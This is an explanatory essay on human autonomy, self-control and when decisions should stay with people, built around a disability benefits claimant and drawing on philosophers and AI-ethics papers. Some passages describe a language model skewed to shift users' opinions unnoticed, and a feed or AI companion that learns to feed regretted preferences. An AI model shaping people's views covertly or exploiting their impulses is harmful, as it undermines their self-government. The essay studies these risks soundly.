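# Human autonomy, self-control and the case for keeping some decisions out of machines' hands

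## Autonomy, self-control and what it means to automate a decision

Governments and firms now use computer systems to make, or help make, decisions that people used to make by themselves, such as who gets a loan, which tax returns to examine more closely, and when a car should brake. Philosophers, lawyers, religious thinkers and technologists disagree about how far this should go. Some hold that certain decisions should stay with people even where a machine would make them better, while others think the better decision-maker should decide, whether or not it is human. Much of the argument, though not all of it, is about human autonomy, which is a person's capacity to govern their life by values and reasons they accept as their own.

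A claim for disability benefit raises most of the issues. Suppose a former warehouse worker has a back condition that keeps her in bed some weeks and lets her walk to the shops in others. The law entitles her to a monthly payment if nobody could reasonably expect her to work. She sends the benefits office a form and letters from her doctor. An official could read the file, perhaps telephone her, and decide. A computer system could instead process the file and recommend an outcome, which an official reviews and may change. Or the system could decide the claim alone and send her the letter.

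Even if all three routes end in the same, legally correct outcome, people may have lost something along the way. The claimant may have lost a listener who could understand that her good weeks and her bad weeks are both real. She may also be relieved, since some people would rather describe their body on a form than to a stranger. The official may have lost the use of a skill and, at the last step, the job. The public, in whose name the office pays or refuses, may have lost a person it can question about the decision. Or perhaps nobody has lost anything, and the claimant simply has her answer sooner. Deciding between these possibilities requires a clearer idea of what autonomy is, and philosophers have at least three accounts of it.

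### Three accounts of autonomy

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and Kant took it nearly literally in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). An autonomous will is "a law to itself". It acts only on rules that it could also will as laws for everyone, and it follows them for that reason. In Kant's example, someone who thinks "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name" takes the rule from a wish for reputation, which lies outside the will. Kant calls this heteronomy. Someone who thinks "I ought not to lie, even if no disgrace would follow" acts autonomously. By this standard, the claimant who mentions her good weeks only because the office might check has done the right thing heteronomously. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with getting one's way. Kant also rests human dignity on it. He writes that something with dignity, unlike something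 with a price, has no equivalent that could replace it. He says that skill and industry in work have a price, which leaves open whether judging a benefit claim is skilled work or something more.

John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), calls Kant's idea moral autonomy and distinguishes it from personal autonomy, which people can show or lack in any part of their lives. The most influential account of personal autonomy starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, so he takes the drug against his own will.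 The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires should prevail, so neither outcome is a victory or a defeat for him.

One difficulty is that the higher desire might itself be the product of someone else's influence. If it must be checked against a still higher one, the checking never ends. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment ends this regress. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, likewise held that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, but added that this identification must itself meet procedural constraints. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, sorts hierarchical accounts by their reply to the regress. Structural accounts such as Frankfurt's focus on how a person's desires fit together, while procedural accounts such as Dworkin's focus on how the person came to endorse them. A recommendation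 feed might shape both what its users want and what they approve of wanting, so those users could meet Frankfurt's conditions for autonomy but not Dworkin's.

On relational accounts, which come mostly from feminist philosophy, examining a person's desires is not enough to determine whether she is autonomous. Mackenzie's *Relational autonomy* describes these accounts as theories of autonomy's social dimensions and of how oppression impairs its development and exercise. A standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, whom Natalie Stoljar discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to another city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his, all without inner conflict. Since she seems to endorse her deference wholeheartedly, Frankfurt's account appears to class her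 as autonomous, which many feminist philosophers find hard to accept. They differ over the role of social conditions. On causal accounts, these conditions develop or stunt the capacities that autonomy needs, while on constitutive accounts they are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, who takes the constitutive view, holds that an enslaved person lacks autonomy whatever her state of mind, because she has no actual power over the main choices in her life.

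The two views differ on how the benefits office affects the claimant's autonomy. If years of being disbelieved had taught her to distrust her own reports of pain, a causal theorist would count the damage to her self-trust. Someone who shares Oshana's view could directly consider the office's power over her income.

The same disagreement runs through official documents on AI, often unacknowledged. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) found that some leave autonomy undefined, while the European Commission's expert group ties it to freedom from unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, and others tie it to the protection of human decision-making power. Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity (whether people's beliefs and values are their own) and agency (whether they can act on them, with meaningful options). Measures that protect one may do nothing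 for the other. For example, a rule against manipulating voters online gives the passenger of a driverless car no say over the car. The benefit claim, as described, is mainly a matter of agency, because nobody is trying to change what the claimant values. But the official's agency is at stake as well as the claimant's. Prunkl's list of threats to agency includes losing opportunities through biased automated decisions, which here could happen to the claimant, and losing competence by routinely handing decisions over, which could happen to the official.

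### Freedom of action and self-control

Freedom of action is the ability to do what one wants, without obstacles and, on some views, with the means to do it. Autonomy concerns the wants themselves. Frankfurt pointed out that people who have lost their freedom of action without knowing it may still form their will as freely as before. In the benefit claim, a refusal limits what the claimant can do with her month but doesn't change her values. If a website instead exploited her shame until she decided that decent people do not apply, all her options would remain open, but one could doubt that the decision was her own.

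Self-control, by contrast, is the capacity to act on one's considered judgment despite temptation or pressure. An official who knows that a file needs another hour but closes it because the queue is long has the right judgment and fails to act on it. Christman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists self-control among the competences that many theories of autonomy require. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Delft University of Technology, similarly treats some control over impulses as part of what separates a self-governing person from a robot vacuum cleaner, which merely runs without supervision.

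Still, autonomy and self-control overlap only partly. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) that, on a strict version of the hierarchical view, an addict who doesn't object to the addiction counts as autonomous even though the craving is irresistible. The Deferential Wife might have strong self-control and use all of it to carry out her husband's plans. Other people hardly need self-control because, as Frankfurt observed, some are moved by kindness whenever they want to be kind. A person can also lack self-control in only one part of life, like Christman's smoker who cannot stop but otherwise governs their own life well enough.

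Control of the system, meaning people's power to direct, correct or stop a machine, is separate from autonomy and self-control. An official may be able to do all three but lack the self-control to intervene late on a Friday.

### How much of a decision a machine can take over

Engineers call cars and weapons "autonomous" when they run without a driver or operator. Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, finds this odd because Kant used the word for something essentially human. The second root of "automation" is a Greek verb for acting offhand or at random, not the word for law found in "autonomy". Regardless of the etymology, a car running by itself is different from a person governing herself, and only the second is autonomy in the philosophers' sense.

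People delegated decisions long before there were computers. Delegation means giving another agent, or a machine, the power to decide or act on one's behalf. A legislature delegates to a benefits office much as the office delegates to its staff. Delegating does not always mean giving up self-government. Buss and Westlund remark that even a person who follows someone else's command acts on her own judgment that she should follow it, and Pesch and colleagues report a view that a system may take over control as long as it does not diminish the person's autonomy. The benefits claimant's position is different because she delegates nothing. The legislature and the office arrange the delegation, and she is subject to the decision that results.

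A machine can also take over part of a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can be automated a little or a lot, independently of the others. For choosing, they give a ten-step scale with several arrangements between the extremes. The computer may narrow the options to a few, or suggest one. It may carry out its suggestion once a person approves, or carry it out unless the person objects within a set time. Applied to the benefit claim, the four functions look roughly like this:

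| Function | Official decides | Official reviews the system's output | System decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Official requests records, may telephone the claimant | System retrieves records from linked databases | System retrieves records from linked databases |
| Analysing | Official weighs the letters against the form | System produces a summary and a score | System produces a summary and a score |
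| Choosing | Official | Official accepts or changes a recommended outcome | System applies a fixed threshold to the score |
| Acting | Official orders payment or sends a refusal | Official's approval releases the payment or the refusal | System releases the payment or the refusal |

In the middle column the official keeps the final choice, but the first two functions can settle much of it beforehand. Suppose the system retrieves the two most recent clinic letters, both from good weeks, and misses the physiotherapist's notes because they are in a database it isn't linked to. The official's screen shows a low score and a summary that reads "walks moderate distances". The official reads the summary with care, applies the law correctly to the facts it gives, and refuses the claim. The official was free to approve the claim or ask for more evidence, but nothing on the screen suggested that any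 was missing. The reverse also happens and is usually harmless. An office can automate payments so that they go out overnight, and still leave the judgment to the official.

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The official in the middle column now has a new task, checking, which may call for different skills from deciding.

In the strict sense, a decision is automated when a machine determines the outcome and no person judges the individual case. Only the last column of the table fits this definition. People wrote the rules, linked the databases and set the threshold, but nobody assessed this woman's back. The boundary is less firm than it looks in the table, because an official who approves every recommendation without reading it has in effect turned the second arrangement into the third.

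### The protected human sphere and two kinds of reason

Some people would forbid the third arrangement for certain decisions, however well it worked. The protected human sphere is the set of decisions or activities that, on a given view, people should keep for themselves whatever machines can do. It differs from the sphere that an individual claims in the name of personal autonomy. As Buss and Westlund describe that claim, she denies that anyone else has authority over what she does unless she grants it. The protected human sphere excludes machines but may allow other people to decide for her. The benefit decision, for example, was never the claimant's to make. An official always made it for her, and the dispute is over whether a person must still do so.

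People disagree about which decisions should be reserved for humans, and whether any should be. The idea that some activities are distinctively human draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Advocates of meaningful human control ask that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands the system and is responsible for its behaviour.

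People give two kinds of reasons for leaving decisions to humans. Accuracy-dependent reasons no longer apply once a machine decides at least as well as a person. Chiodo, who served for years on a committee managing the assessment of publications at her university, describes software trained on scientific and technical articles that wrongly classified some humanities articles as missing from a citation index, although the index listed their journals. That is a good reason to have a person check, but only until somebody fixes the software. A benefit system that misreads conditions that come and go would provide the same kind of reason.

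A reason for keeping a decision with people is independent of accuracy if it would remain even if the machine never erred. Chiodo also argues that people hand hard choices to machines to escape responsibility, using the machine as a scapegoat. If that is a fault, better software does not correct it. A manager who installed a flawless system to avoid ever facing a claimant again would be evading responsibility as much as one who installed a bad system for the same reason.

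Doubt about whether anyone can verify a machine's record belongs with the accuracy-dependent reasons, because good enough testing would remove it. Accuracy also presupposes a standard. Whether the claimant's doctor signed the letter has a right answer, but whether one could "reasonably expect" her to work may be partly a matter of judgment, on which two conscientious officials could differ without either being mistaken. An accuracy-independent reason can also be weak. Someone might slightly prefer a human voice on the telephone however much the machine improved, yet that preference might matter less than avoiding a month's wait.

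Defenders of a protected human sphere in the full sense want to keep it whatever machines become able to do, so only reasons that don't depend on how accurate machines are can support it. Someone who wants officials to decide disability claims only because current software misreads fluctuating conditions is asking for something more temporary, and should be willing to let the software decide once it reads those conditions as well as the officials do.

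## The view that people should make their own choices

One reason for leaving a decision with a person, however accurate machines become, is that the decision is about her own life. Suppose the former warehouse worker's back improves and she wonders whether to retrain as a bookkeeper. A system trained on thousands of careers might predict better than she can which job would suit her. Many people would say that she should still choose for herself, even if she would choose a little worse. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

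1. Governing one's own life has value beyond the results it brings.
2. Governing one's own life requires making its significant choices oneself.
3. Some automation takes significant choices away from people.
4. So there is a reason against such automation, even where its results are good.

The conclusion is only that there is a reason, which other reasons may outweigh. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, treat respect for autonomy as a stringent duty that only weightier considerations can override. They also show why premise 2 has to be about significant choices. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they note that restricting religious freedom is serious, whereas having to stop at a red light hardly violates anyone's autonomy.

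Each premise has critics. People who think decisions should go to whoever decides best tend to doubt premise 1. Others object to premise 2, arguing that delegating a choice is itself a way of governing one's life. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, considers a similar argument and mostly attacks its version of premise 3, replying that AI assistants need not undermine their users' autonomy. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, an essay in Noema magazine, doubts that anyone has ever governed their own life in the way premises 1 and 2 seem to assume.

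Premise 1 is hard to prove. In *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, Calvo, Peters and colleagues report that people who experience more autonomy at work, in class or in sport persist longer, perform better and feel better. But if a life run by machines brought the same benefits, these findings would give nobody a reason to object to it. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that autonomy is valuable in itself and is part of human dignity. This supports the premise more directly, though anyone who doubts the premise will probably doubt this too. Perhaps the best one can do is imagine that the system enrols the woman in exactly the course she would have picked after a year of thought, and that she ends up just as happy. If she has still missed something by not choosing it herself, premise 1 is true. Many people, though not everyone, will feel that she has.

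### How automation could take choices away

Prunkl distinguishes authenticity from agency, so premise 3 can be read in two ways. A system might interfere with a person's motives, or it might stop her from acting on them.

Prunkl lists manipulation, deception and adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is on offer, as threats to authenticity. If a careers website shows the woman only warehouse and cleaning jobs, she may stop wanting to be a bookkeeper even though no one lied to her. Threats to agency include lost opportunities, lost competence, the loss of basic freedoms (through mass surveillance, for example) and paternalism, which means overriding someone's will for her own good. A website that blocked the woman's application because it predicted she would fail the course would be paternalistic even if the prediction was right.

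Threats to agency and threats to authenticity call for different tests. To find a threat to agency, Prunkl asks whether a system limits basic liberties or opportunities, or prevents people from carrying out decisions that matter to their lives. Comparing what a person could do before and after the system was introduced would answer much of this. Authenticity is harder to test because someone first has to decide which influences are acceptable. Prunkl suggests Christman's test, which counts a desire as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. A designer who wants to know whether a feed manipulates its users therefore can't rely on clicks alone, and has to ask users whether, on reflection, they stand by what they chose.

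Laitinen and Sahlgren start from what people owe one another and ask what follows for machines. Only moral agents have duties, and no existing AI system seems to be one. But a clock that doesn't show the time is a bad clock, even though it has broken no duty. They call the standard it fails an "ought-to-be" norm and think similar norms apply to AI systems, which ought to be such that they do not obstruct human autonomy. Designers, sellers, users and legislators have the duty to make sure the systems meet these norms.

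They work out what the norm requires by asking what a human being in the system's place would owe. People should not coerce each other, so a system should not do to its users what would be coercion if a person did it. Someone who nudges others should be ready to admit it when asked, and users who ask should likewise be told about a system's nudges. They consider paternalism wrong by default, but allow exceptions where the interference would very probably prevent a substantial harm, does more good than harm, and restricts the person as little as possible. The careers website would fail the last condition, since its operators could have told the woman about the prediction instead.

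They also reject the claim that a recommendation undermines autonomy merely because a machine made it. When Spotify suggests a song, the listener can ignore it. Automation undermines autonomy when, for instance, it is secret, or when it tracks what people click on and misses what they would like to want, such as a feed that keeps offering new games to someone trying to give them up. So premise 3 is true of some automation and false of plenty more, but the argument only requires it to be true of some.

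### Advice that the user cannot check

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, look at people who use AI to help them decide, such as doctors, drivers and financial professionals. They argue that autonomy can be local, so a doctor may lose it in diagnosis while still running the rest of her life well. In their view, autonomy within a domain consists of skilled competence, meaning the ability to make informed judgments there, and domain values that are authentically the person's own.

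The argument that opaque advice damages competence starts with ordinary tools. Skilled people use most tools without thinking about them until something seems wrong, and then they stop and check. A damaged shovel looks and feels damaged. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see when a patient stops holding their breath, and pauses the scan because the image would be inaccurate. AI systems mostly lack such signals. An input unlike anything in the training data may produce a wrong answer that looks as confident as the right ones. A doctor using the system then knows its overall accuracy but can't tell which recommendations to doubt. She relies on it too much or too little, and either way she loses track of whether her decisions serve the ends she cares about.

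This worry depends largely on accuracy, because a system that never failed would not need to signal failure. The threat to values is different, because a system could get every fact right and still change what its users care about. Buijsman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who asked people to write posts on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model skewed towards one side. Their posts leaned the model's way, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the skew when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted it. According to Buijsman and colleagues, people cannot judge whether a change in their values fits who they are unless they can become aware of the change. But the experiment is weak evidence for lasting change, because an opinion about social media is hardly a core value and Buijsman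 and colleagues only postulate that such shifts build up over time.

They don't object to every loss of autonomy. A programmer who can no longer write much code unaided but builds better software with an assistant may have lost some autonomy in one task and gained more overall. For cases where the judgment matters, one remedy they suggest is to tell users when to be suspicious. NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient requesting opioids might be addicted, can count painkillers that the patient bought for a pet. A note that a vet wrote the prescription would alert the doctor to this. Another remedy is to give people and machines separate jobs. In a trial of breast-cancer screening by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, so the radiologist kept practising the skill instead of correcting a machine all day.

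Institutions can undermine people's freedom to make their own choices. Doctors are free to disagree with NarxCare, but those who prescribe more than it advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk their licences.

### Delegating as a way of choosing

Suppose the benefits office had refused the woman's claim and she hired a lawyer to appeal. The lawyer decides which medical letters to submit, which arguments to drop and how to word the rest. She could do all of this herself, but she would probably lose. Hiring the lawyer seems to be an exercise of self-government. If so, premise 2 is false, because she can govern her life without making all of its significant choices, as long as she decides who makes them. An AI agent would then threaten her autonomy no more than a lawyer does.

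Several of the writers already mentioned accept much of this. Calvo and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which they understand as willingness, from independence, so a person can be willingly dependent or be forced to be independent. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that delegating can be an autonomous act, and that it does not in itself compromise autonomy when people do it deliberately and without coercion, and it leaves them time for things they find more meaningful. They borrow the idea of "meta-autonomy", the power to decide which decisions to take, from Floridi and colleagues.

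Danaher gives the most detailed defence. He tests AI assistants against the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomous choice. The person must choose for reasons she can understand, have an adequate range of valuable options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. An assistant may well help with options, because it can sort through more films or flights than anyone could compare. Its recommendations can be opaque, but Danaher argues that someone who follows advice she doesn't understand can still understand why she defers to it, and that a serious problem arises only if deferring becomes completely automatic. He takes manipulation more seriously and thinks it will need regulation.

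The objection applies only to choices that people hand over themselves. This is one reason Danaher sets aside government and commercial uses of AI, which also raise their own issues of accountability and fairness. The woman chose her lawyer but not the system that refused her claim, so the benefits office cannot rely on the objection.

People can autonomously decide to hand over choices and end up no longer autonomous. Hiring someone shows that the woman was governing her life that day, but not whether she will be governing it a year later. The lawyer example is persuasive partly because the client keeps so much control. She can ask why he dropped an argument, refuse a settlement or find another lawyer. He is also supposed to be on her side. Calvo and colleagues argue that people often mistake algorithms for impartial extensions of themselves when the algorithms actually represent the interests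 of third parties, such as advertisers. But lawyers can be disloyal and somebody could build a loyal agent, so this difference is a reason to choose an agent carefully and does not show that hiring one is a mistake.

People also often delegate without deciding to. *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a post on LessWrong, describes asking a phone where to eat, choosing between two vendors' quotes and letting software rephrase an email. Later that week the author tried to list the past few days' decisions and could not cleanly separate those they had made from those they had merely approved. This is one person's impression, and the author is unsure whether it is any worse than ordinary, beneficial offloading. Still, it comes close to the automatic deference that Danaher regards as a serious problem. His answer is that people already do a great deal without thinking, from driving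 to saying "I love you" back. He isn't convinced that habits are different because they are the person's own while a company controls the software, since people also pick up habits from outside, such as deferring to their social superiors.

The lawyer example shows that premise 2 is too strong. A better version is that people govern their own lives only if they make the significant choices themselves or delegate those choices on terms that leave them in charge. With this change, the argument still counts against automation that makes such choices without leaving people in charge.

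### Terms that leave a person in charge

A person plausibly stays in charge of a choice she has delegated if she knew what she was delegating, can end the arrangement, and could then make the choice herself.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law could require a warning label on poisons without violating anyone's liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case. By the same reasoning, someone who delegates to a machine should know its main dangers and whose interests it serves, but need not know how it works.

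Some recent papers on AI agents define delegation as revocable. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), handing over goals without keeping any authority "dissolves delegation". A self-driving car counts as delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, but the power to shut a system down is not enough by itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise requires clear roles and boundaries along with the transfer of authority and responsibility. But these definitions can't show that there is anything wrong with an irrevocable transfer.

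Mill argued that the freedom to make one's own choices has a limit, using the case of a man who sells himself into slavery. The reason for letting people dispose of their own lives is their freedom, and this man uses his freedom to end it. When a person stays in an arrangement voluntarily, others can presume that it suits him, but a slave cannot leave, so his staying doesn't show that slavery suits him. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom does not require a person to be "free not to be free". Gerald Dworkin, whom the philosopher Andrew Sneddon quotes on the passage, thought the main consideration was preserving the man's liberty to make future choices.

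Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, objects to restricting people for the sake of their future choices. It may increase their freedom, which he defines as the opportunity to act on one's desires. But it reduces their autonomy, which for him is the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and to take responsibility for the consequences. If someone truly wants to give up a choice for good, whoever forbids it takes a choice from her too. This is a strong objection to a ban. It leaves standing the narrower point that a person who has given up a choice for good no longer governs that part of her life, however freely she gave it up. How much that matters depends on how much of her life it covers. Mill's slave hands over everything at once, whereas someone who irrevocably lets a machine pick her socks has lost very little. (Binding oneself in advance against a temptation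 is a harder case, because there the person wants her later self to be unable to back out.)

To take a decision back from a machine, people need the skill to make it as well as permission. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* ranks technologies by how they affect judgment. Some augment it, some arrange the options, some simulate it by offering ready-made answers, and some replace it. The essay argues that replacement is the worst for autonomy because people learn to deliberate by deliberating, and those who stop may keep "the status of autonomous individuals but lack the habits". *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, a talk from Santa Clara University, describes a possible future in which everyone except a few architects depends on processes they do not understand. How much skill people lose is a factual question, however, and the Cosmos Institute essay concedes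 that airline pilots still know how to fly after decades of autopilot.

Requiring people to be able to do the delegated task themselves would be too strict. The woman could never have argued her own appeal. She needs to know what she wants from it, to notice if it is going badly, and to have someone else to turn to.

### A route planner, an investment agent and a message writer

A route planner poses little threat to autonomy. A driver who lets her phone choose the way to the hospital knows roughly what it does and can ignore any turn it suggests. Her sense of direction may get worse, but the choice between two ring roads is rarely significant. Danaher advises people to consider whether they value a task mainly for its result, and how likely they are to find themselves without the assistant. By that test, a tourist doesn't need to learn the streets, but an ambulance driver in a city with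 patchy signal does.

An investment agent is a harder case. Suppose the woman wins her appeal and gives her back payment to an agent that buys and sells funds for her. She needs to know how much risk it takes, and whether the company behind it earns more when it trades more. She can switch it off at any time, but that will not recover money it has already lost, so she would do well to limit in advance what it may do without asking her. She also needs to be able to tell whether it is doing badly. This is difficult in a rising market, where reckless and prudent strategies may both make money, and she has the same problem as the doctor who gets no failure signals. She could still be in charge without knowing how to pick a fund if she decided what the money is for and how much she could bear to lose.

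An assistant that writes her personal messages seems to meet all the conditions. She knows what it is doing, can change any draft, and can go back to writing for herself tomorrow. But the experiment with the skewed language model suggests that if she barely reads the drafts, she might take on some of the assistant's opinions along with its phrases. Some people also find out what they feel by deciding what to say to a sister. The sister may have a complaint too. The philosopher Evan Selinger, whom Danaher discusses, objects to apps that send affectionate texts on a schedule, because part of the value of such a message is that the sender was thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher takes this seriously for affectionate messages, but points out that a text saying one has arrived safely only has to be true. If Selinger is right, the sister loses something even though the sender governed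 her own life throughout. That loss would have to come from the worth of the activity itself, which the argument from autonomy leaves out.

People's own preferences follow a different order. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about tasks in nine areas of life. Respondents favoured handing over the entire task in 25.3% of answers about communication, the highest share of the nine, compared with 21.1% for travel and 17.0% for personal finance. The communication figure is an average over five tasks, so it doesn't show that a quarter of people want AI to write to their family. Some respondents wanted the AI to do the work but ask before any major change, although only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override.

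Trust in the agent predicted how much people wanted to automate far better than worry about a less fulfilling life did. One extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about 0.47 points more desired automation, and one extra point of worry with about 0.08 points less. If trust is mainly confidence that the agent will do the job well, much of people's reluctance may fade as agents improve. But trust could equally be about whether the agent serves the user's interests or someone else's.

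### Whether anyone was ever self-governing

So far the argument has assumed that people can govern their own lives. Cavalli thinks Western philosophy has badly exaggerated this ability. He quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of autonomy free from all outside influence a "philosophical fantasy". He also cites experiments at Lund University in which researchers asked people to choose the most attractive face, then handed them a picture of one they had not chosen. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had picked it. Cavalli proposes treating autonomy as a process that expands and contracts with a person's environment. He draws on the biologist Francisco Varela, who held that a living thing maintains itself only through constant exchange with its surroundings.

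The Lund experiments involved a trivial choice and may show little about how people choose a career. But they raise a problem for the test that Prunkl takes from Christman, because someone who sincerely endorses a choice on reflection may be endorsing one she never made. Asking users whether they endorse their choices is still better than counting clicks, but their answers are not conclusive.

Danaher starts from nearly the same observation but is much less worried. He says people's preferences were never entirely their own making, and that for centuries the Church shaped what ordinary Europeans could choose. He thinks AI nudges differ from older ones only in degree, while Cavalli thinks they differ in kind. A political speech has an author and a message that listeners can identify and reject, whereas a feed keeps rearranging the setting in which people form their preferences. This contrast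 is probably too sharp, since a religious upbringing also influences people before they can object, and feeds have owners. It seems more useful to ask how easily a person can discover and refuse an influence, whether it comes from a church or a feed.

Much of the original argument still holds. Cavalli wants to keep informed consent in medicine, personal responsibility in criminal law and the protection of private conscience against the state. His complaint about feeds also makes sense only if some surroundings help people think and others hinder them. Premise 1 can therefore stand as the claim that more self-government is better than less, whether or not anyone has it completely.

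If anything, Premise 3 covers more than before, because automation could take a choice away without taking over any particular decision. If nearly everyone used a route planner and the city stopped maintaining its road signs, every driver would remain free to switch the planner off, but one who did would get lost and could do little about it alone. Cavalli therefore wants to protect individuals and the environments in which they think. He suggests giving people back some of the tasks that demand hard thought, automating those that demand little, and placing the burden of proof on whoever deploys the technology. Somebody would have to decide which tasks to give back and which to automate. Cavalli wants users to take part in that decision, and denies that he is proposing a paternalistic redesign of how people behave.

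## How automated systems weaken or support self-control

A person can make all her own choices and still not do what she thinks best. Suppose the former warehouse worker enrols on the bookkeeping course. On Monday she decides to spend Friday evening studying for a practice test on Sunday. On Friday she watches videos instead, though nobody stops her from studying, and on Sunday she wishes she had studied.

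She also did not lose control of herself the way a drunk or furious person does. The philosophers Heath and Anderson stress in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2009) that people who procrastinate choose to do so at the time. Her preference changed on Friday and had changed back by Sunday.

### How a preference reverses

In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) describes temptation as a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Experiments on people and other animals have found that the value of a reward falls with delay along a hyperbolic curve. In the curve's simplest form, a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A / (1 + kD) today, where k measures impatience. Suppose the videos are worth 40 to the woman, a good test result is worth 100, and k is 1.

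| When she compares them | Videos on Friday | Test result on Sunday | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 / (1 + 4) = 8 | 100 / (1 + 6) = 14.3 | Studying |
| Friday evening | 40 / (1 + 0) = 40 | 100 / (1 + 2) = 33.3 | Videos |

Between Monday and Friday, the videos become five times as attractive, while the test result becomes only about 2.3 times as attractive. The two are equally attractive eight hours before the videos start, so at breakfast on Friday she still means to study, but by mid-afternoon she would rather watch videos.

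Under exponential discounting, which economists traditionally treat as rational, this can't happen. If each day of delay took 30% off the value of any reward, the test result would be worth about 1.2 times as much as the videos at every moment from Monday to Friday.

Ainslie reports that exponential curves describe the financial choices of about half of adults better than hyperbolic curves do, and suggests that these people learned to compensate for an inborn tendency. Hunger, sexual arousal and strong emotion can also tip a choice towards the nearer reward. But if the woman knows on Monday that her preference will change, she can do something about it then, whatever the cause.

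### Precommitment, and which self to trust

The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment, or binding oneself in advance. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) gave an everyday example. He knew he would want to watch the late movie, so he asked for a hotel room without a television, and said he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

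Precommitment deliberately removes one of the conditions for staying in charge of a delegated choice, being able to end the arrangement. The justification is that the person who later wants to end it is in some sense the wrong one to ask. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

Schelling found it harder than he had expected to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes others should support. He considered a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith burn his wound closed. It seemed obvious that the sailors were right to hold him down, but Schelling noticed that he was in no pain himself when he made that judgment, just as people who condemn lying in bed are usually already up. He concluded that he was siding with the Ahab who wanted to live, and that he had no way to work out whether life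 was worth the pain.

Schelling reports a test that Elster proposed for deciding which of two selves is authentic. Usually only one self plans ahead to constrain the other, and that may be the authentic one. The test favours the woman's Monday self, because on Friday she is unlikely to be planning ways to disrupt next week's studying. But the self that plans ahead can be wrong. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia who taught themselves to control what they eat and can no longer stop. Heath and Anderson cite a study of women who had decided to give birth without pain relief. Most changed their minds in labour, and nearly all of those gradually returned to their original view within three months, though one could easily think they understood the question best during labour.

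This uncertainty may be one reason for the law's caution. Schelling points out that nobody can make a legally binding promise to herself. A guest at a weight-loss camp can make her payment conditional on the camp keeping her there, but the camp can't hold her when she asks to leave. The law often imposes a delay, for example between applying for something and getting it, which can stop someone from acting on an impulse while still letting her act on a settled change of mind.

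### The extended will

Heath and Anderson argue that self-control depends partly on a person's surroundings, which they think philosophers overlook. Most people cannot multiply 43 by 87 in their heads but can do it easily with a pencil, because the paper holds the intermediate results. Similarly, self-controlled people often have ordinary willpower but have arranged their lives so that they rarely need it.

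Some of these arrangements are triggers, such as running shoes left in front of the coffee maker. Others are "chutes", which make the right action easier, or "ladders", which make the wrong one harder. Removing a bookmark to a distracting website is a ladder, and so is the program Software Time Lock, which blocks its owner's web access during hours she has chosen. Other people also help by setting deadlines or nagging with permission. First- and second-year college students procrastinate much more than the general public, yet this predicts little about how they work elsewhere. Heath and Anderson attribute this to students having left behind the desk, the routine and the parents that used to keep them working.

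People rely on some supports that they did not build themselves. Television stations used to stop broadcasting around midnight, which made it easier to go to bed, whereas the woman's phone has no such cutoff. No viewer had chosen the midnight shutdown, and few could have recreated it alone once it was gone. Heath and Anderson admit that this reliance on outside supports could seem to justify paternalism. It also means that a change in technology can weaken people's self-control without changing anything inside their heads.

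### Learning from what people do

A feed can weaken self-control more than a television that never signs off, because it adapts to the viewer. Suppose it picks each video by predicting how long she will watch. It collects hours of data when she watches on Friday evening, but almost none from her decision on Monday to study instead. The feed therefore gets better at satisfying the preference she will regret, even if nobody designed it to exploit her. An AI companion would have the same bias if its developer trained it on how long people kept talking, and unlike a video, it could answer when she said she ought to go to bed.

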